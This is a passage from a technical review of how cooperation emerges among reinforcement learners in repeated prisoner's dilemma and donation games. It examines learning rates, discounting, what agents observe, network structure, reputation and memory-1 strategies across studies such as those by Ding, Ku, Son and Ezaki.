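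The result suggests that the recovery in the large group may also depend on synchrony. However, a coincidence between two agents takes only two simultaneous changes, compared with thousands among 10,000 agents, though agents that all receive the same payoff may synchronize more easily.

Two stateless learners can also go through phases of cooperation and defection in the prisoner's dilemma itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) approximate the learning process with continuous-time equations for each agent's values for its two actions. The equations change abruptly whenever an agent's preferred action changes, and for some payoffs and starting points the dynamics are chaotic.

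A related effect appears in agents that are not reward learners. In *Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations* (2010), each agent chooses a separate action for each opponent, and half of the actions are cooperative at the start. With synchronous updating, cooperation came to dominate. With asynchronous updating, it settled at the initial share of mutually cooperating pairs. Only synchronous updating lets both members of a defecting pair switch to cooperation in the same step.

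Some authors also use "asynchronous" for learners that update only the value of the action they have just used. The learners of Di and colleagues are asynchronous in this sense, although they all act at the same moments. Conjeaud and colleagues list this kind of updating, a low exploration rate and simultaneous timing among the conditions for stateless learners to cooperate.

### Two learners that remember the last round

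A learner that observes its partner's moves can retaliate, so cooperation no longer depends on lucky timing. *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) studies two Q-learners that play each other repeatedly. Each agent's state is what both players did in the last round, so it has four states and eight values to learn. The payoffs are R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, which makes this a donation game in which the benefit is six times the cost, and the exploration rate is 0.01. Ding and colleagues discarded the first 4 million rounds, averaged over the next several million, and repeated each setting 50 times.

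The outcome depends on both the learning rate α and the discount factor γ:

| α | γ | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (long memory) | 0.9 (long foresight) | almost always mutual cooperation |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | a mixture of mutual cooperation and mutual defection |
| 0.9 (short memory) | 0.5 | almost always mutual defection |
| 0.1 (long memory) | 0.1 (short foresight) | mostly mutual defection, with regular returns to cooperation |

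In the cooperative region, both agents learn win-stay, lose-shift. An agent following this policy cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. When one agent defects against a cooperator, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

This retaliation deters defection when agents give enough weight to future rewards. With γ = 0.9, cooperating forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that defects once against a win-stay, lose-shift partner earns 1.2 now, nothing in the next round, and 1 per round after that. This is worth 1.2 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.3, or 0.7 less than cooperating. With γ = 0.3 the difference shrinks to 0.1, and with γ below 0.2 defecting earns more.

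Foresight also determines whether the victim retaliates. A victim that defects in the next round gets nothing then and mutual cooperation afterwards, which is worth 9 when γ = 0.9. If it keeps cooperating, the partner may exploit it every other round. It would then earn 1 and −0.2 in turn, which is worth only 4.3. With γ = 0.3, the order reverses, and tolerating exploitation is worth 1.03 against 0.43 for retaliating. Writing r for T − R, which is 0.2 here, Ding and colleagues find that retaliation is worth more if

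γ > (√(5 + 2r + r²) − 1 − r)/2

This gives about 0.57. They found that near the edge of the cooperative region, one agent sometimes kept cooperating while the other exploited it. They suggest that this tolerance may be an early sign that cooperation is about to fail.

Long memory, meaning a low α, protects cooperation from accidental defections. Suppose both agents use win-stay, lose-shift with γ = 0.9, and one of them defects while exploring. The other earns −0.2, then 0, and then 1 per round again, for a discounted total of 7.9. Its value for cooperating after mutual cooperation falls from 10 to 10 − 2.1α. With α = 0.1 this is 9.79, still above the 9.3 for defecting, and it would take four such accidents in quick succession to bring it below 9.3. With α = 0.5 the value drops to 8.95, and the agent will defect the next time both have cooperated. Ding and colleagues make the same point in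 terms of predictability, since cooperation needs partners whose preferences stay stable and a high α makes preferences change with every surprise.

Their estimate of the largest learning rate that sustains cooperation is

α = r/(1 + r − γ²)

which gives 0.51 for γ = 0.9 and 0.23 for γ = 0.57. Together with the condition on γ, it matches the simulated boundary well, but the reasoning behind it is less convincing. It considers an agent that exploits a tolerant partner every other round. If the partner happens to defect in the same round, the exploiter's value for defecting falls, and with α above 0.51 one such accident is enough to make it cooperate again. By itself, this means that a high learning rate helps to end exploitation, so it does not explain why the cooperative region lies at low learning rates.

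Exploration had no consistent effect on cooperation. Ding and colleagues compared cooperation before and after switching it off at 4 million rounds. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, exploration raised cooperation when the temptation was small and lowered it when the temptation was larger. Exploration made little difference where the agents had settled firmly on one pattern.

### How long cooperation lasts

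Since the agents never stop exploring, neither cooperation nor defection is permanent. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) therefore measure the share of time that two learners spend using each pair of strategies. The states are again the moves of the last round. With four states and two actions, each agent has 16 possible strategies, which makes 256 pairs. They prove that, if α is small enough, the learners can always move between any two pairs in which every strategy is a best response to some opponent.

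They argue that a pair of strategies lasts longer if the values of the two actions are further apart, because chance is then less likely to reverse their order. In the game of Ding and colleagues with γ = 0.9, ignoring exploration, the smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift is 0.7. If both agents always defect, the gap is 0.2, the payoff an agent loses by cooperating once with a defector, so cooperation should last longer. With γ = 0.3, the gap under win-stay, lose-shift is only 0.1, so defection should last longer.

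Meylahn and Schäfer use such comparisons to derive a boundary that predicts whether cooperation will dominate. In simulations across many payoffs and learning settings, its predictions had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 would mean no errors. Cooperation can dominate here even though exploration stays constant. This matters for the debate over pricing algorithms, because some economists have argued that learners cooperate only when exploration fades over time.

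*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two learners with one-round memory that start by defecting can first learn to switch to cooperation after mutual defection, and then learn to keep cooperating, if they explore rarely and have suitable starting values. Mutual defection steadily lowers the value of defecting, as it does in the large group studied by Di and colleagues, but here the agents also learn a policy that sustains cooperation.

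Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated pairs of learners with α and ε between 0.01 and 0.1. He found that cooperation depends on S, the payoff of a cooperator who meets a defector. S plays no part in the standard condition for cooperation to be an equilibrium under grim trigger, a strategy that defects forever after one defection. Schaefer's measure combines all the payoffs with γ into a ratio of how strongly the game favours cooperation to how strongly it favours defection. Cooperation appears when this ratio reaches a critical value, which rises in proportion to ε, so learners that explore more need a game that favours cooperation more strongly. His learners' cooperation rates also correlated above 0.8 with those of people in laboratory experiments.

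### What the learners observe

Long memory and foresight are not enough if the agents observe too little. Zheng, Ding and colleagues fixed α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, which lie in the most favourable region in the earlier study, but let each agent see only one of the two moves from the last round.

When both agents saw only their partner's move, cooperation was unstable even when the temptation to defect was small. When both saw only their own move, mutual cooperation was stable as long as the benefit was at least about 5.5 times the cost. Between about 4.1 and 5.5 times, a pair ended in lasting cooperation or lasting defection depending on its starting values. Below about 4.1 times, it always defected.

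In a third version, one agent saw its own move and the other saw its partner's, so both responded to the same agent's moves. Cooperation emerged, broke down and formed again. The watched agent had more to lose by defecting, because its partner responded to its moves, and the partner learned to exploit it. At r = 0.3, where the benefit is 4.3 times the cost, cooperation averaged about 25 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when each agent saw only its own move.

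The payoff memory was the same in all three versions, so the differences come from what the agents observed. In this kind of learner, α affects how reliably an agent keeps to a policy, but the states determine which policies it can learn.

### Earlier models of reward learning

The idea that learners can reach cooperation by chance predates these Q-learning studies. In the 1955 Bush–Mosteller model, an agent has a probability of taking each action and an aspiration, the payoff it regards as satisfactory. Payoffs above the aspiration make the agent more likely to repeat the action, and payoffs below it make the agent less likely to.

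Suppose both agents cooperate with probability 0.5 and have an aspiration of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.5 and the payoffs that Ding and colleagues use. Each agent's probability of cooperating rises to 0.68 if both cooperate, because they are satisfied, and also if both defect, because they are dissatisfied. If only one defects, both probabilities fall to 0.25, because the defector is satisfied with defecting and the cooperator is dissatisfied with cooperating. A lucky run of matching moves can therefore bring both agents close to certain cooperation, which each further round of mutual cooperation reinforces.

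Flache and Macy (2002) call this "stochastic collusion". They showed that the Bush–Mosteller model and the Roth–Erev model, in which an agent chooses actions in proportion to the payoffs they have accumulated, are special cases of one general learning model. Both lead to cooperation through a random walk, but the general model revealed hidden assumptions that limit how widely this holds. They also studied Bush–Mosteller learners in the snowdrift game and in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best response to a cooperator.

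Learning can also spread by evolution. In *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, Tanabe and Masuda (2011) let reward learners compete with agents that do not learn, and found that learning enabled cooperation to evolve. They interpret this as an example of the Baldwin effect, in which learning speeds up evolution towards the best behaviour.

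In a model from Galla (2011), *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, longer memory reduced cooperation. Two players choose between always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat. Each keeps a fading total of what every strategy would have earned against the other player's choices, and picks strategies with higher totals more often. With no forgetting, the players ended up always defecting. With moderate forgetting, they could settle near a mixture of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation. With very fast forgetting, they chose almost at random.

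When the players also adjusted their strategies after seeing only a few of each other's choices, they cycled persistently between cooperation and defection. Their average behaviour was close to tit-for-tat. Galla attributes the cycles to random sampling errors, which keep pushing the players away from a mix of strategies they would otherwise settle into.

Galla's result is compatible with the finding that long memory helps Q-learners, because forgetting works differently in his model. His players add up payoffs instead of averaging them. If a strategy would earn 3 in every round, its total approaches 300 when players forget 1 per cent per round, but only 30 when they forget 10 per cent. Faster forgetting therefore shrinks the differences between strategies' totals and makes choices more random. In the deterministic version of the model, the outcome depends only on the ratio of the forgetting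 rate to how strongly players respond to their totals. In Q-learning, α affects how quickly values change but not the level they settle at, so changing it does not make choices more random in this way.

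## How the number of neighbours affects agents that learn from their own rewards

Two Q-learners that play only each other can cooperate for long periods if they learn slowly, give enough weight to future rewards and observe suitable moves. In a network, an agent's partners also respond to agents it never meets. Most studies of reward learners on networks find that cooperation is higher when each agent has few neighbours. The same is often true of agents that copy others, but the explanation must be different because reward learners do not imitate each other.

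### A peak at three neighbours

Ku and colleagues placed 2,500 Q-learners on a square lattice and varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12. Agents with up to four neighbours drew them at random from the adjacent sites. Those with five to eight also used diagonal sites, and those with more than eight also used sites two steps away. In each round, every agent made one move against all its neighbours and averaged the payoffs. Its state was the number of neighbours that had cooperated in the previous round. The learning settings were α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, which favour cooperation between two learners. The benefit was 1.1 and the cost 0.1.

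Cooperation rose as the number of neighbours increased to about three, then fell. Under the rule b/c > k, this benefit-to-cost ratio would favour cooperation among copying agents with up to ten neighbours, but the rule concerns cooperation's chance of taking over the population, not the share of cooperative moves.

Even with three neighbours, cooperation was modest. Averaged over the population, agents valued defecting more than cooperating in every state, so the cooperation came from agents whose learned values differed from the average. Agents were more inclined to cooperate when a larger share of their neighbours did, a pattern known as conditional cooperation. At almost every share, agents with three neighbours were slightly more inclined to cooperate than agents with other numbers of neighbours.

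The number of neighbours also changed how long agents kept to one move:

- With one neighbour, agents defected almost all the time and switched moves in about 2 per cent of rounds. Ku and colleagues attribute the few cooperative moves to exploration.
- With two neighbours, agents cooperated for about 8 rounds at a time and defected for about 20.
- With three, the runs lasted about 6 and 15 rounds. An agent that alternates between runs of these lengths cooperates in a little under 30 per cent of rounds, which gives a rough idea of the level at the peak.
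- With twelve, an agent cooperated for only one round before defecting again. It switched in 14 per cent of rounds, so it cooperated in about 7 per cent of them.

Ku and colleagues repeated the experiment on scale-free networks, where some agents have few neighbours and others, called hubs, have many. Cooperation was highest among agents with four neighbours, and hubs almost never cooperated. But among agents that copy others and add up their payoffs, cooperating hubs sustain cooperation.

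### Too little information or too much to learn

According to Ku and colleagues, the peak occurs because an agent with one neighbour has too little information to recognise a chance for mutual cooperation, while an agent with twelve has too many states to learn what to do in each.

An agent with many neighbours has difficulty because it hardly ever visits some of its table entries. The number of entries does not look like a problem in itself, since an agent with twelve neighbours has 26 and each simulation ran for two million rounds. But if each neighbour independently cooperates in 7 per cent of rounds, exactly six of the twelve will cooperate in only about 140 of the two million. If the agent prefers to defect in that state, it will try cooperating there less than once on average. With three neighbours who each cooperate 30 per cent of the time, the rarest state, in which all three cooperate,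 comes up about 54,000 times.

Ku and colleagues point out that rare states have little direct effect on the overall level of cooperation. But these states matter if cooperation is to grow. An agent with twelve neighbours rarely sees several of them cooperate at once, so when they do, it has learned almost nothing about whether joining them would increase its reward.

The way the agents update their tables also makes it hard for them to learn the consequences of a move. Neighbours choose at the same moment as the agent, so the agent's move cannot affect the state that follows it. If neighbours respond to a defection, they do so one round later, and the agent then subtracts the loss from the value of the move it is making at that time. An agent can therefore learn a move's consequences only if it repeats the move for several rounds, so that the delayed loss counts against the same move. This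 would help to explain why cooperation was higher where agents kept to their moves for several rounds. It also fits the earlier results for pairs, where cooperation was stable when each learner saw its own last move and unstable when each saw only its partner's.

When agents have more neighbours, each neighbour also responds less to any single agent. Suppose a neighbour's chance of cooperating rises by 50 percentage points as its own neighbours go from all defecting to all cooperating. If every agent has k neighbours, one that always cooperates raises that chance by 0.5/k compared with one that always defects. This raises its average payoff by 1.1 × 0.5/k, while cooperating lowers it by 0.1. The gain is 0.18 with three neighbours, which makes steady cooperation better, but only 0.07 with eight, which makes steady defection better. In this example, steady defection becomes better once agents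 have six or more neighbours, even though they have no difficulty learning.

Hubs let us compare these explanations. A hub's influence depends on how many neighbours its neighbours have. If each of them has four links, the hub gains 0.14 from steady cooperation in the same example, which is more than the cost. By this reasoning, hubs should cooperate more than agents whose neighbours are mostly hubs. In the simulations hubs cooperated less, so the difficulty of learning probably matters more for them. A hub with 50 links has 102 table entries and spends most of its time in a few of them.

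Cooperation may be low with one neighbour simply because few links run in both directions. In the lattice model as described, each agent draws its own neighbours, so a link may run only one way. If agents draw independently, the chance that a neighbour also responds to the agent rises from one in four with one neighbour to a half with two, three quarters with three and certainty with four. Some of the rise in cooperation between one and three neighbours could therefore come from having more two-way links. On scale-free networks, however, links always run both ways, and cooperation still rose with the number of neighbours up to four.

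Ku and colleagues also tested their account with an approximate calculation that ignores spatial structure. They took from the simulations the share of agents that preferred to cooperate in each state, and calculated how often agents would be in each state. The calculation reproduces the peak, so the peak does not seem to require clusters of cooperators. It matches the simulations very well for one neighbour and reasonably well for many, but less well for two to four, where neighbours' moves are correlated. Because the calculation takes the agents' preferences from the simulations, it does not explain why those preferences are strongest with three neighbours.

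### Memory and the number of neighbours

The learning rate that best supports cooperation depends on the number of neighbours. When Ku and colleagues raised the learning rate α, which shortened the agents' memory of payoffs, cooperation fell among agents with few neighbours and rose among agents with many. Cooperation still peaked at a small number of neighbours, but the peak was lower.

Agents with few neighbours visit every state often, so a small learning rate α gives them reliable values that one unusual round cannot overturn. Agents with many neighbours visit some states too rarely to learn much about them with a small α. If an agent cooperates only once in a particular state, α = 0.1 moves the value of cooperating there a tenth of the way from its random starting point to the new estimate, while α = 0.5 moves it halfway. The larger α makes the value less reliable but also less dependent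 on the starting point.

A long memory can therefore help in a sparse network and hurt in a dense one. This effect comes from the state table, because a learner that keeps only one value per action has two values to learn, however many opponents it meets, and no rarely visited states where a long memory would slow its learning.

The weight given to future rewards, γ, had a larger effect. Cooperation fell as γ fell, and at 0.7 or below it was negligible for every number of neighbours. For the same payoffs, a condition that Ding and colleagues derived for two learners implies that retaliating against a defector is worthwhile when γ is above about 0.59. Agents on the lattice therefore seem to need a higher γ to cooperate than pairs do, although those pairs also observed their own last move. In a review, Zheng and colleagues describe a spatial model with deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks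 in place of tables. In that model, raising γ enlarged the clusters of cooperators until everyone cooperated.

### Playing one random neighbour at a time

In the lattice experiment, the number of opponents and the size of the table rise together. A second experiment from 2026 keeps the number of states fixed. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi trained 32 deep Q-learners, each with its own neural network. In every round, each agent plays one randomly chosen neighbour and any neighbour that chose it. It sees only its current opponent's previous move. The benefit is five times the cost, γ is 0.99 and each run lasts 100,000 rounds.

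Son and colleagues generated 100 networks of each of three types and measured how often both players defected in the last 100 rounds.

- In random graphs, any two agents are linked with the same probability, which varied from 0.1 to 1. This gives between 3 and 31 neighbours on average. Above a probability of 0.2, or about 6 neighbours, most runs ended in complete mutual defection.
- In scale-free networks, each new agent brought one to four links, which gives about 2 to 7 neighbours on average. Mutual defection rose with the number of links.
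- In small-world networks, agents start on a ring with four links each, and the simulation then redirects some of the links at random. Mutual defection tended to rise with the share of redirected links, but the trend was weaker.

Across all three network types, mutual defection was more common when the average path between two agents was shorter. In scale-free networks, the rate of mutual defection never exceeded 60 per cent when the average path was longer than 3 links, but it exceeded 80 per cent in many networks with an average path shorter than 2.5 links. A low rate of mutual defection does not necessarily mean that agents cooperate, because one agent may be exploiting the other.

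A growing table cannot explain this result, because each agent distinguishes only two states however many neighbours it has. Son and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that adding neighbours has a similar effect to lowering the discount factor, γ. In their game, against a partner that plays tit-for-tat, always cooperating has a long-run value of 20 when γ = 0.99, and always defecting has a value of −19.5. As γ falls, the two values move closer together, becoming equal at γ = 0.2, the cost divided by the benefit. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same kind of opponent several times in a row, so it has less reason to care how its current opponent will respond.

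Whether this could push agents below 0.2 depends on which future meetings count. Suppose, for illustration, that only the same opponent can punish a defection. If only an immediate rematch counts, it happens with probability 1/k, so the weight on the opponent's response is 0.99/k. If later rematches also count, the next one comes after k games on average, so the weight is about 0.99<sup>k</sup>.

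| Neighbours (k) | Only an immediate rematch counts | Later rematches count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.198 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 0.03 | 0.73 |

If only immediate rematches count, the weight falls below 0.2 at five neighbours, close to where defection took over in the random graphs. If later rematches count too, the weight is far above 0.2 even when every agent is linked to every other, and cooperation should still be worthwhile. The learners discount rewards by only 1 per cent per game, so discounting alone would not make them ignore later rematches. The explanation works only if the agents fail to learn about consequences that arrive after games with other opponents.

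An agent sees its opponent's last move, whoever that move was against, so a retaliating agent can punish a defection against somebody else. If all of an agent's neighbours retaliated, a defection would be punished in its very next game, however many neighbours it had. More neighbours can therefore weaken the incentive to cooperate only if their strategies differ, for example if some of them always defect. The learners also face the same difficulty as those on the lattice, since an agent's move does not affect the state it sees next.

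The other explanation is that defection spreads through the network sooner when paths are short, because an agent that learns to defect affects its neighbours first. Son and colleagues use the small-world networks to support this explanation, because these always have four links per agent on average. On the original ring, half of the pairs of an agent's neighbours are linked to each other. Redirecting links shortens paths, but it also breaks up these triangles and gives some agents more links than others. The experiment therefore shows that the arrangement of links matters at a fixed density, but not that path length is the cause.

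### Fixed neighbours and new ones

*Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (Ezaki and Masuda, 2017) tested whether it matters that neighbours stay the same, which neither experiment above did. It compared fixed networks with networks in which agents changed places after every round. The 100 agents were Bush–Mosteller learners, which repeat moves that earn more than their aspiration and avoid those that earn less. They formed a ring, each linked to the nearest agents on both sides, and played the donation game with c = 1 and a benefit of 2 or 6. They initially cooperated with probability 0.8.

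Fixed neighbours increased cooperation only when the benefit was large and agents had few neighbours. With b = 6 and k = 2, agents cooperated more on the fixed ring than on the shuffled one, but with b = 2 there was little difference. The advantage also shrank as k rose. Ezaki and Masuda found the same pattern across a range of aspiration levels and error rates. The pattern resembles the rule b/c > k, although these agents do not copy each other.

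The aspiration helps to explain this. In the main simulations it was 1, and payoffs were averages over an agent's neighbours. With b = 6, a cooperator with two neighbours earns 2 if one of them cooperates, so it is satisfied and becomes more likely to cooperate again. Two adjacent cooperators can therefore reinforce each other's cooperation whatever their other neighbours do. A cooperator with six neighbours needs at least three of them to cooperate to be satisfied, so a pair is not enough. With b = 2, a cooperator earns at most 1, which never exceeds its aspiration, so nothing reinforces cooperation in either network. Ezaki and Masuda also measured how much more likely cooperators were than defectors to have cooperating neighbours. The difference was positive on the fixed ring where cooperation was common, and about zero when agents changed places.

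Fixed neighbours can also be a disadvantage. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues trained 400 agents with neural networks. Each agent learns when to cooperate, given its own reputation and those of the agents it meets, and how to rate those agents. Reputation runs from 0 to 1 and affects an agent's reward. In the main experiments, an agent with a reputation of 1 keeps its full payoff, while one with a reputation of 0 keeps 60 per cent of it.

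The table shows the share of cooperative moves for two values of the temptation T. A cooperator that met a defector always lost 0.33.

| Opponents in each round | T = 1.30 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 fixed neighbours | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 4 fixed neighbours | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 8 fixed neighbours | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1 new opponent | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 new opponents | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 8 new opponents | 0.00 | 0.00 |

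Cooperation collapses as the number of opponents rises from four to eight, whether or not the opponents stay the same. Ren and colleagues conclude that reputation may not be enough when agents face too many opponents at once. But as in the lattice experiment, adding opponents also increases the number of games and the amount an agent must observe. Here it also increases the total reward, because agents add up their payoffs, so these results do not show which change causes the collapse.

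With four opponents, agents cooperated more when the opponents changed every round than when they were fixed. This may be because reputation changes the payoffs. Suppose cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors a reputation of 0. At T = 1.37, a defector then gets only 0.82 from a cooperator, while mutual cooperation gives each agent 1. Cooperating earns more than defecting if more than about 65 per cent of an agent's opponents cooperate. When opponents change every round, all agents face roughly the same mixture over time, so the whole population can pass this level together. With fixed neighbours, cooperators at the edge of a cluster keep meeting the same defectors and may stay below it.

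Without reputation, having fixed neighbours did little to raise cooperation among these learners. Ren and colleagues also trained agents that saw only their neighbours' past moves and received ordinary payoffs. On a lattice with four neighbours, cooperation stayed below 25 per cent even when a cooperator lost nothing against a defector. Under similar payoffs, agents that copy their neighbours can form lasting clusters of cooperators.

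Some kind of local learning may be needed for clusters to help. According to the review by Zheng and colleagues, Wang, Shi and Zhou (2025) found that reward learners benefit from spatial structure only if they interact and learn in overlapping local neighbourhoods. Among agents that copy others, a mismatch between the interaction and learning networks can help cooperation under weak selection. Among these reward learners, a mismatch removed the benefit of spatial structure, so results about separate learning networks do not necessarily apply to both kinds of agent.

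In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be a Double-Edged Sword for Cooperation on Higher-Order Networks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed agents that copy others with agents that learn from their own rewards. The agents interacted on hypergraphs, networks in which one link can join a whole group. Smaller groups led to more cooperation. The reward learners reduced cooperation when the dilemma was mild and increased it when the dilemma was severe. Because the population contained both kinds of agent, the effect of group size may come from the copying agents, the learners or how the two interact.

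### Empty sites

Removing agents from a lattice also leaves the others with fewer neighbours, but for reward learners the resulting increase in cooperation can be misleading. Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025), in *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, placed Q-learners on a square lattice of 10,000 sites and left some sites empty. Each agent's state was its own last move, and its payoff was its only information about its neighbours. The payoffs were R = 1, S = P = 0 and T between 1 and 2.

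Cooperation rose steadily as the lattice emptied. Among copying agents, by contrast, it peaks a little above the percolation threshold.

Much of the increase among the learners comes from agents with no neighbours. Such an agent always earns 0, so both moves have the same value and it chooses at random. When only 10 per cent of sites are occupied, about 66 per cent of agents have no neighbours, and their random choices alone produce a cooperation level of 33 per cent across the population. The temptation T had little effect on cooperation at this density, as one would expect when most agents are not playing anyone.

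When half the sites are occupied, only 6 per cent of agents are isolated, and their random choices add just 3 percentage points to the cooperation rate. Any larger increase at that density must have another cause. One is that S and P are both 0, so an agent whose neighbours all defect earns the same from either move, as an isolated agent does. Mangold and colleagues explain similarly why cooperation does not disappear at high temptation even on a full lattice. Once everyone defects, nobody earns anything, and the population settles into a mixture of the two moves. In the donation game, cooperating with a defector lowers an agent's payoff, so agents with neighbours would not be indifferent in this way.

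Mangold and colleagues also used α = 0.75 and γ = 0.8, so their agents had a much shorter payoff memory than those of Ku and colleagues. Their results therefore provide little evidence on whether agents with long memories would benefit from empty sites.

In a further version of the model, Mangold and colleagues confirmed that the peak at intermediate density depends on copying. They replaced the agents' two actions with copying the best-scoring neighbour and moving to an adjacent empty site, and the agents still used Q-learning to choose between them. At T = 1.4, defectors took over at almost all densities and rates of movement. When agents moved slowly, however, cooperation survived around the percolation threshold, where clusters of cooperators formed and resisted invasion. The peak came closer to the threshold as movement slowed. When agents moved quickly, defectors broke into the clusters.

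### Why more opponents sometimes help

For most of the learners in this section, more opponents reduce cooperation. The learners studied by Di and colleagues instead need many opponents to cooperate, and cooperation almost disappears when each agent meets fewer than a certain number per round. The studies differ in what an agent observes and in what an additional opponent changes.

| Study | What an agent observes besides its payoff | What increases with more neighbours or opponents | Effect on cooperation |
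|---|---|---|---|
| Di and colleagues | nothing | the number of games averaged into each payoff | appears above a threshold |
| Ku and colleagues | how many neighbours cooperated | games per payoff and the size of the table | peaks at three or four neighbours, then falls |
| Son and colleagues | the current opponent's last move | the pool from which opponents come | falls |
| Ren and colleagues | its own and its opponents' reputations | games per round and reputations to consider | collapses between four and eight |
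| Mangold and colleagues | its own last move | games per round | falls |

In Di and colleagues' study, having more opponents makes each learner's payoff a better guide to how much the whole population cooperates, without making learning harder.

In the experiment of Son and colleagues, adding neighbours gives an agent a larger variety of opponents but not a better estimate of how much they cooperate. An agent plays about two games per round on average, however many neighbours it has. It learns from each game separately, and each payoff reflects the action of only one opponent.

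On a lattice, an agent with more neighbours averages over more games, but the average describes only its own neighbourhood. Agents that make the same move therefore receive different payoffs, and no shared signal could make thousands of them switch to cooperation together, the way they do in the model of Di and colleagues. An accurate average is also not enough to make agents cooperate, since hubs in scale-free networks almost always defect, even though a hub with 50 neighbours has a precise measure of the cooperation around it.

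The two groups of studies also involve different kinds of cooperation. The learners of Di and colleagues cooperate in bursts and do not respond to anyone's moves, whereas agents in the lattice experiment cooperate more when their neighbours do. This second kind of cooperation depends on influencing a few particular partners, and each additional neighbour weakens that influence.

Some comparisons remain uncertain because the studies cover different ranges. Ren and colleagues tested at most eight new opponents per round in a population of 400, while the large groups of Di and colleagues have 10,000 agents that can all play each other. Cooperation might return among reputation learners if they had many more than eight opponents.

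More information can also help cooperation. In *Interaction state Q-learning promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues gave Q-learners on a lattice information about their neighbours' payoffs, and cooperation increased significantly. When this information had a suitable weight, cooperators and defectors formed a chessboard pattern. Payoffs show how well the neighbours are doing, which a count of cooperators does not, so the kind of information matters as well as the amount.

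The form in which agents receive information about their neighbours also matters. The review by Zheng and colleagues describes Q-learners in a public goods game on a lattice that observe only whether cooperators or defectors are more numerous around them. These learners cooperate at a much lower multiplier than copying agents need. Their Q-table also stays the same size however many neighbours they have. Repeating the experiment of Ku and colleagues with these learners, from one neighbour to twelve, would show how much of the fall in cooperation beyond three neighbours comes from the growing Q-table and how much from each agent's weaker influence on its neighbours.

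## Remembered moves and reciprocity on networks

On a lattice, most of the reward learners described so far make the same move against all their neighbours. If such an agent defects to punish one neighbour, it also withdraws its help from the others. An agent that plays a separate game with each neighbour, and remembers that neighbour's moves, can limit its help to neighbours that help it. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. It can work between two agents without a network, but on a network it makes having few neighbours much less important.

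Reciprocity works only if partners are likely enough to meet again. If each round of the donation game is followed by another with probability δ, the continuation probability, a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each earn an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − δ). An agent that always defects earns b from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. The tit-for-tat players earn more than the defector if δ is above c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, games need to last more than 1.5 rounds on average.

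### Rules that respond to past moves

A memory-1 strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the last round. With the agent's own move written first, the outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), and win-stay, lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1). A reactive-1 strategy responds only to the partner's move, so it needs just two probabilities. Tit-for-tat is reactive, but win-stay, lose-shift is not, because its response to a defection depends on what the agent did.

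Memory-n strategies use both players' moves from the last n rounds, and reactive-n strategies use only the partner's. A counting strategy is simpler still, since it uses only the number of times the partner cooperated in those rounds. The number of deterministic strategies, in which every probability is 0 or 1, grows at very different rates:

| Rounds remembered | Memory-n | Reactive-n | Reactive-n counting |
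|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 256 | 16 |

Knowing its own last move helps an agent recover from mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, and they take turns defecting until another accident. Win-stay, lose-shift players return to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection. According to *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, when errors are rare, tit-for-tat players cooperate with each other in only half of rounds, while win-stay, lose-shift players almost always cooperate.

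Win-stay, lose-shift is stable if b is at least 2c. An agent that always defects against it earns b every other round, or b/2 on average, which is then no more than the b − c from mutual cooperation. Only two other deterministic memory-1 strategies cooperate fully with themselves under rare errors. One always cooperates and the other defects only after mutual defection, and neither is ever stable.

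### Longer memory against shorter memory

It seems natural that a player who remembers more should have an advantage. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that this is not so when two players repeat the same game indefinitely. Suppose player X remembers one round and player Y remembers a thousand. The proof replaces Y's strategy with a memory-1 strategy that produces the same scores:

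1. Both scores depend only on how often each pair of moves occurs.
2. Once the last round is known, nothing earlier affects X's next move.
3. For each of the four possible outcomes of the last round, take Y's average probability of cooperating over all the longer histories that end in that outcome, weighted by how often each history occurs.
4. A memory-1 strategy with these four averages makes every pair of moves occur as often as before, so both players earn the same.

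For example, suppose Y plays tit-for-two-tats, defecting only if its partner has defected twice in a row, and X chooses each move by tossing a coin. When X defects, there is a one-half chance that it also defected the round before, so Y cooperates after half of X's defections and after all of its cooperative moves. A player with a one-round memory can match these rates by forgiving each defection with probability one half. Both strategies cooperate in three quarters of all rounds.

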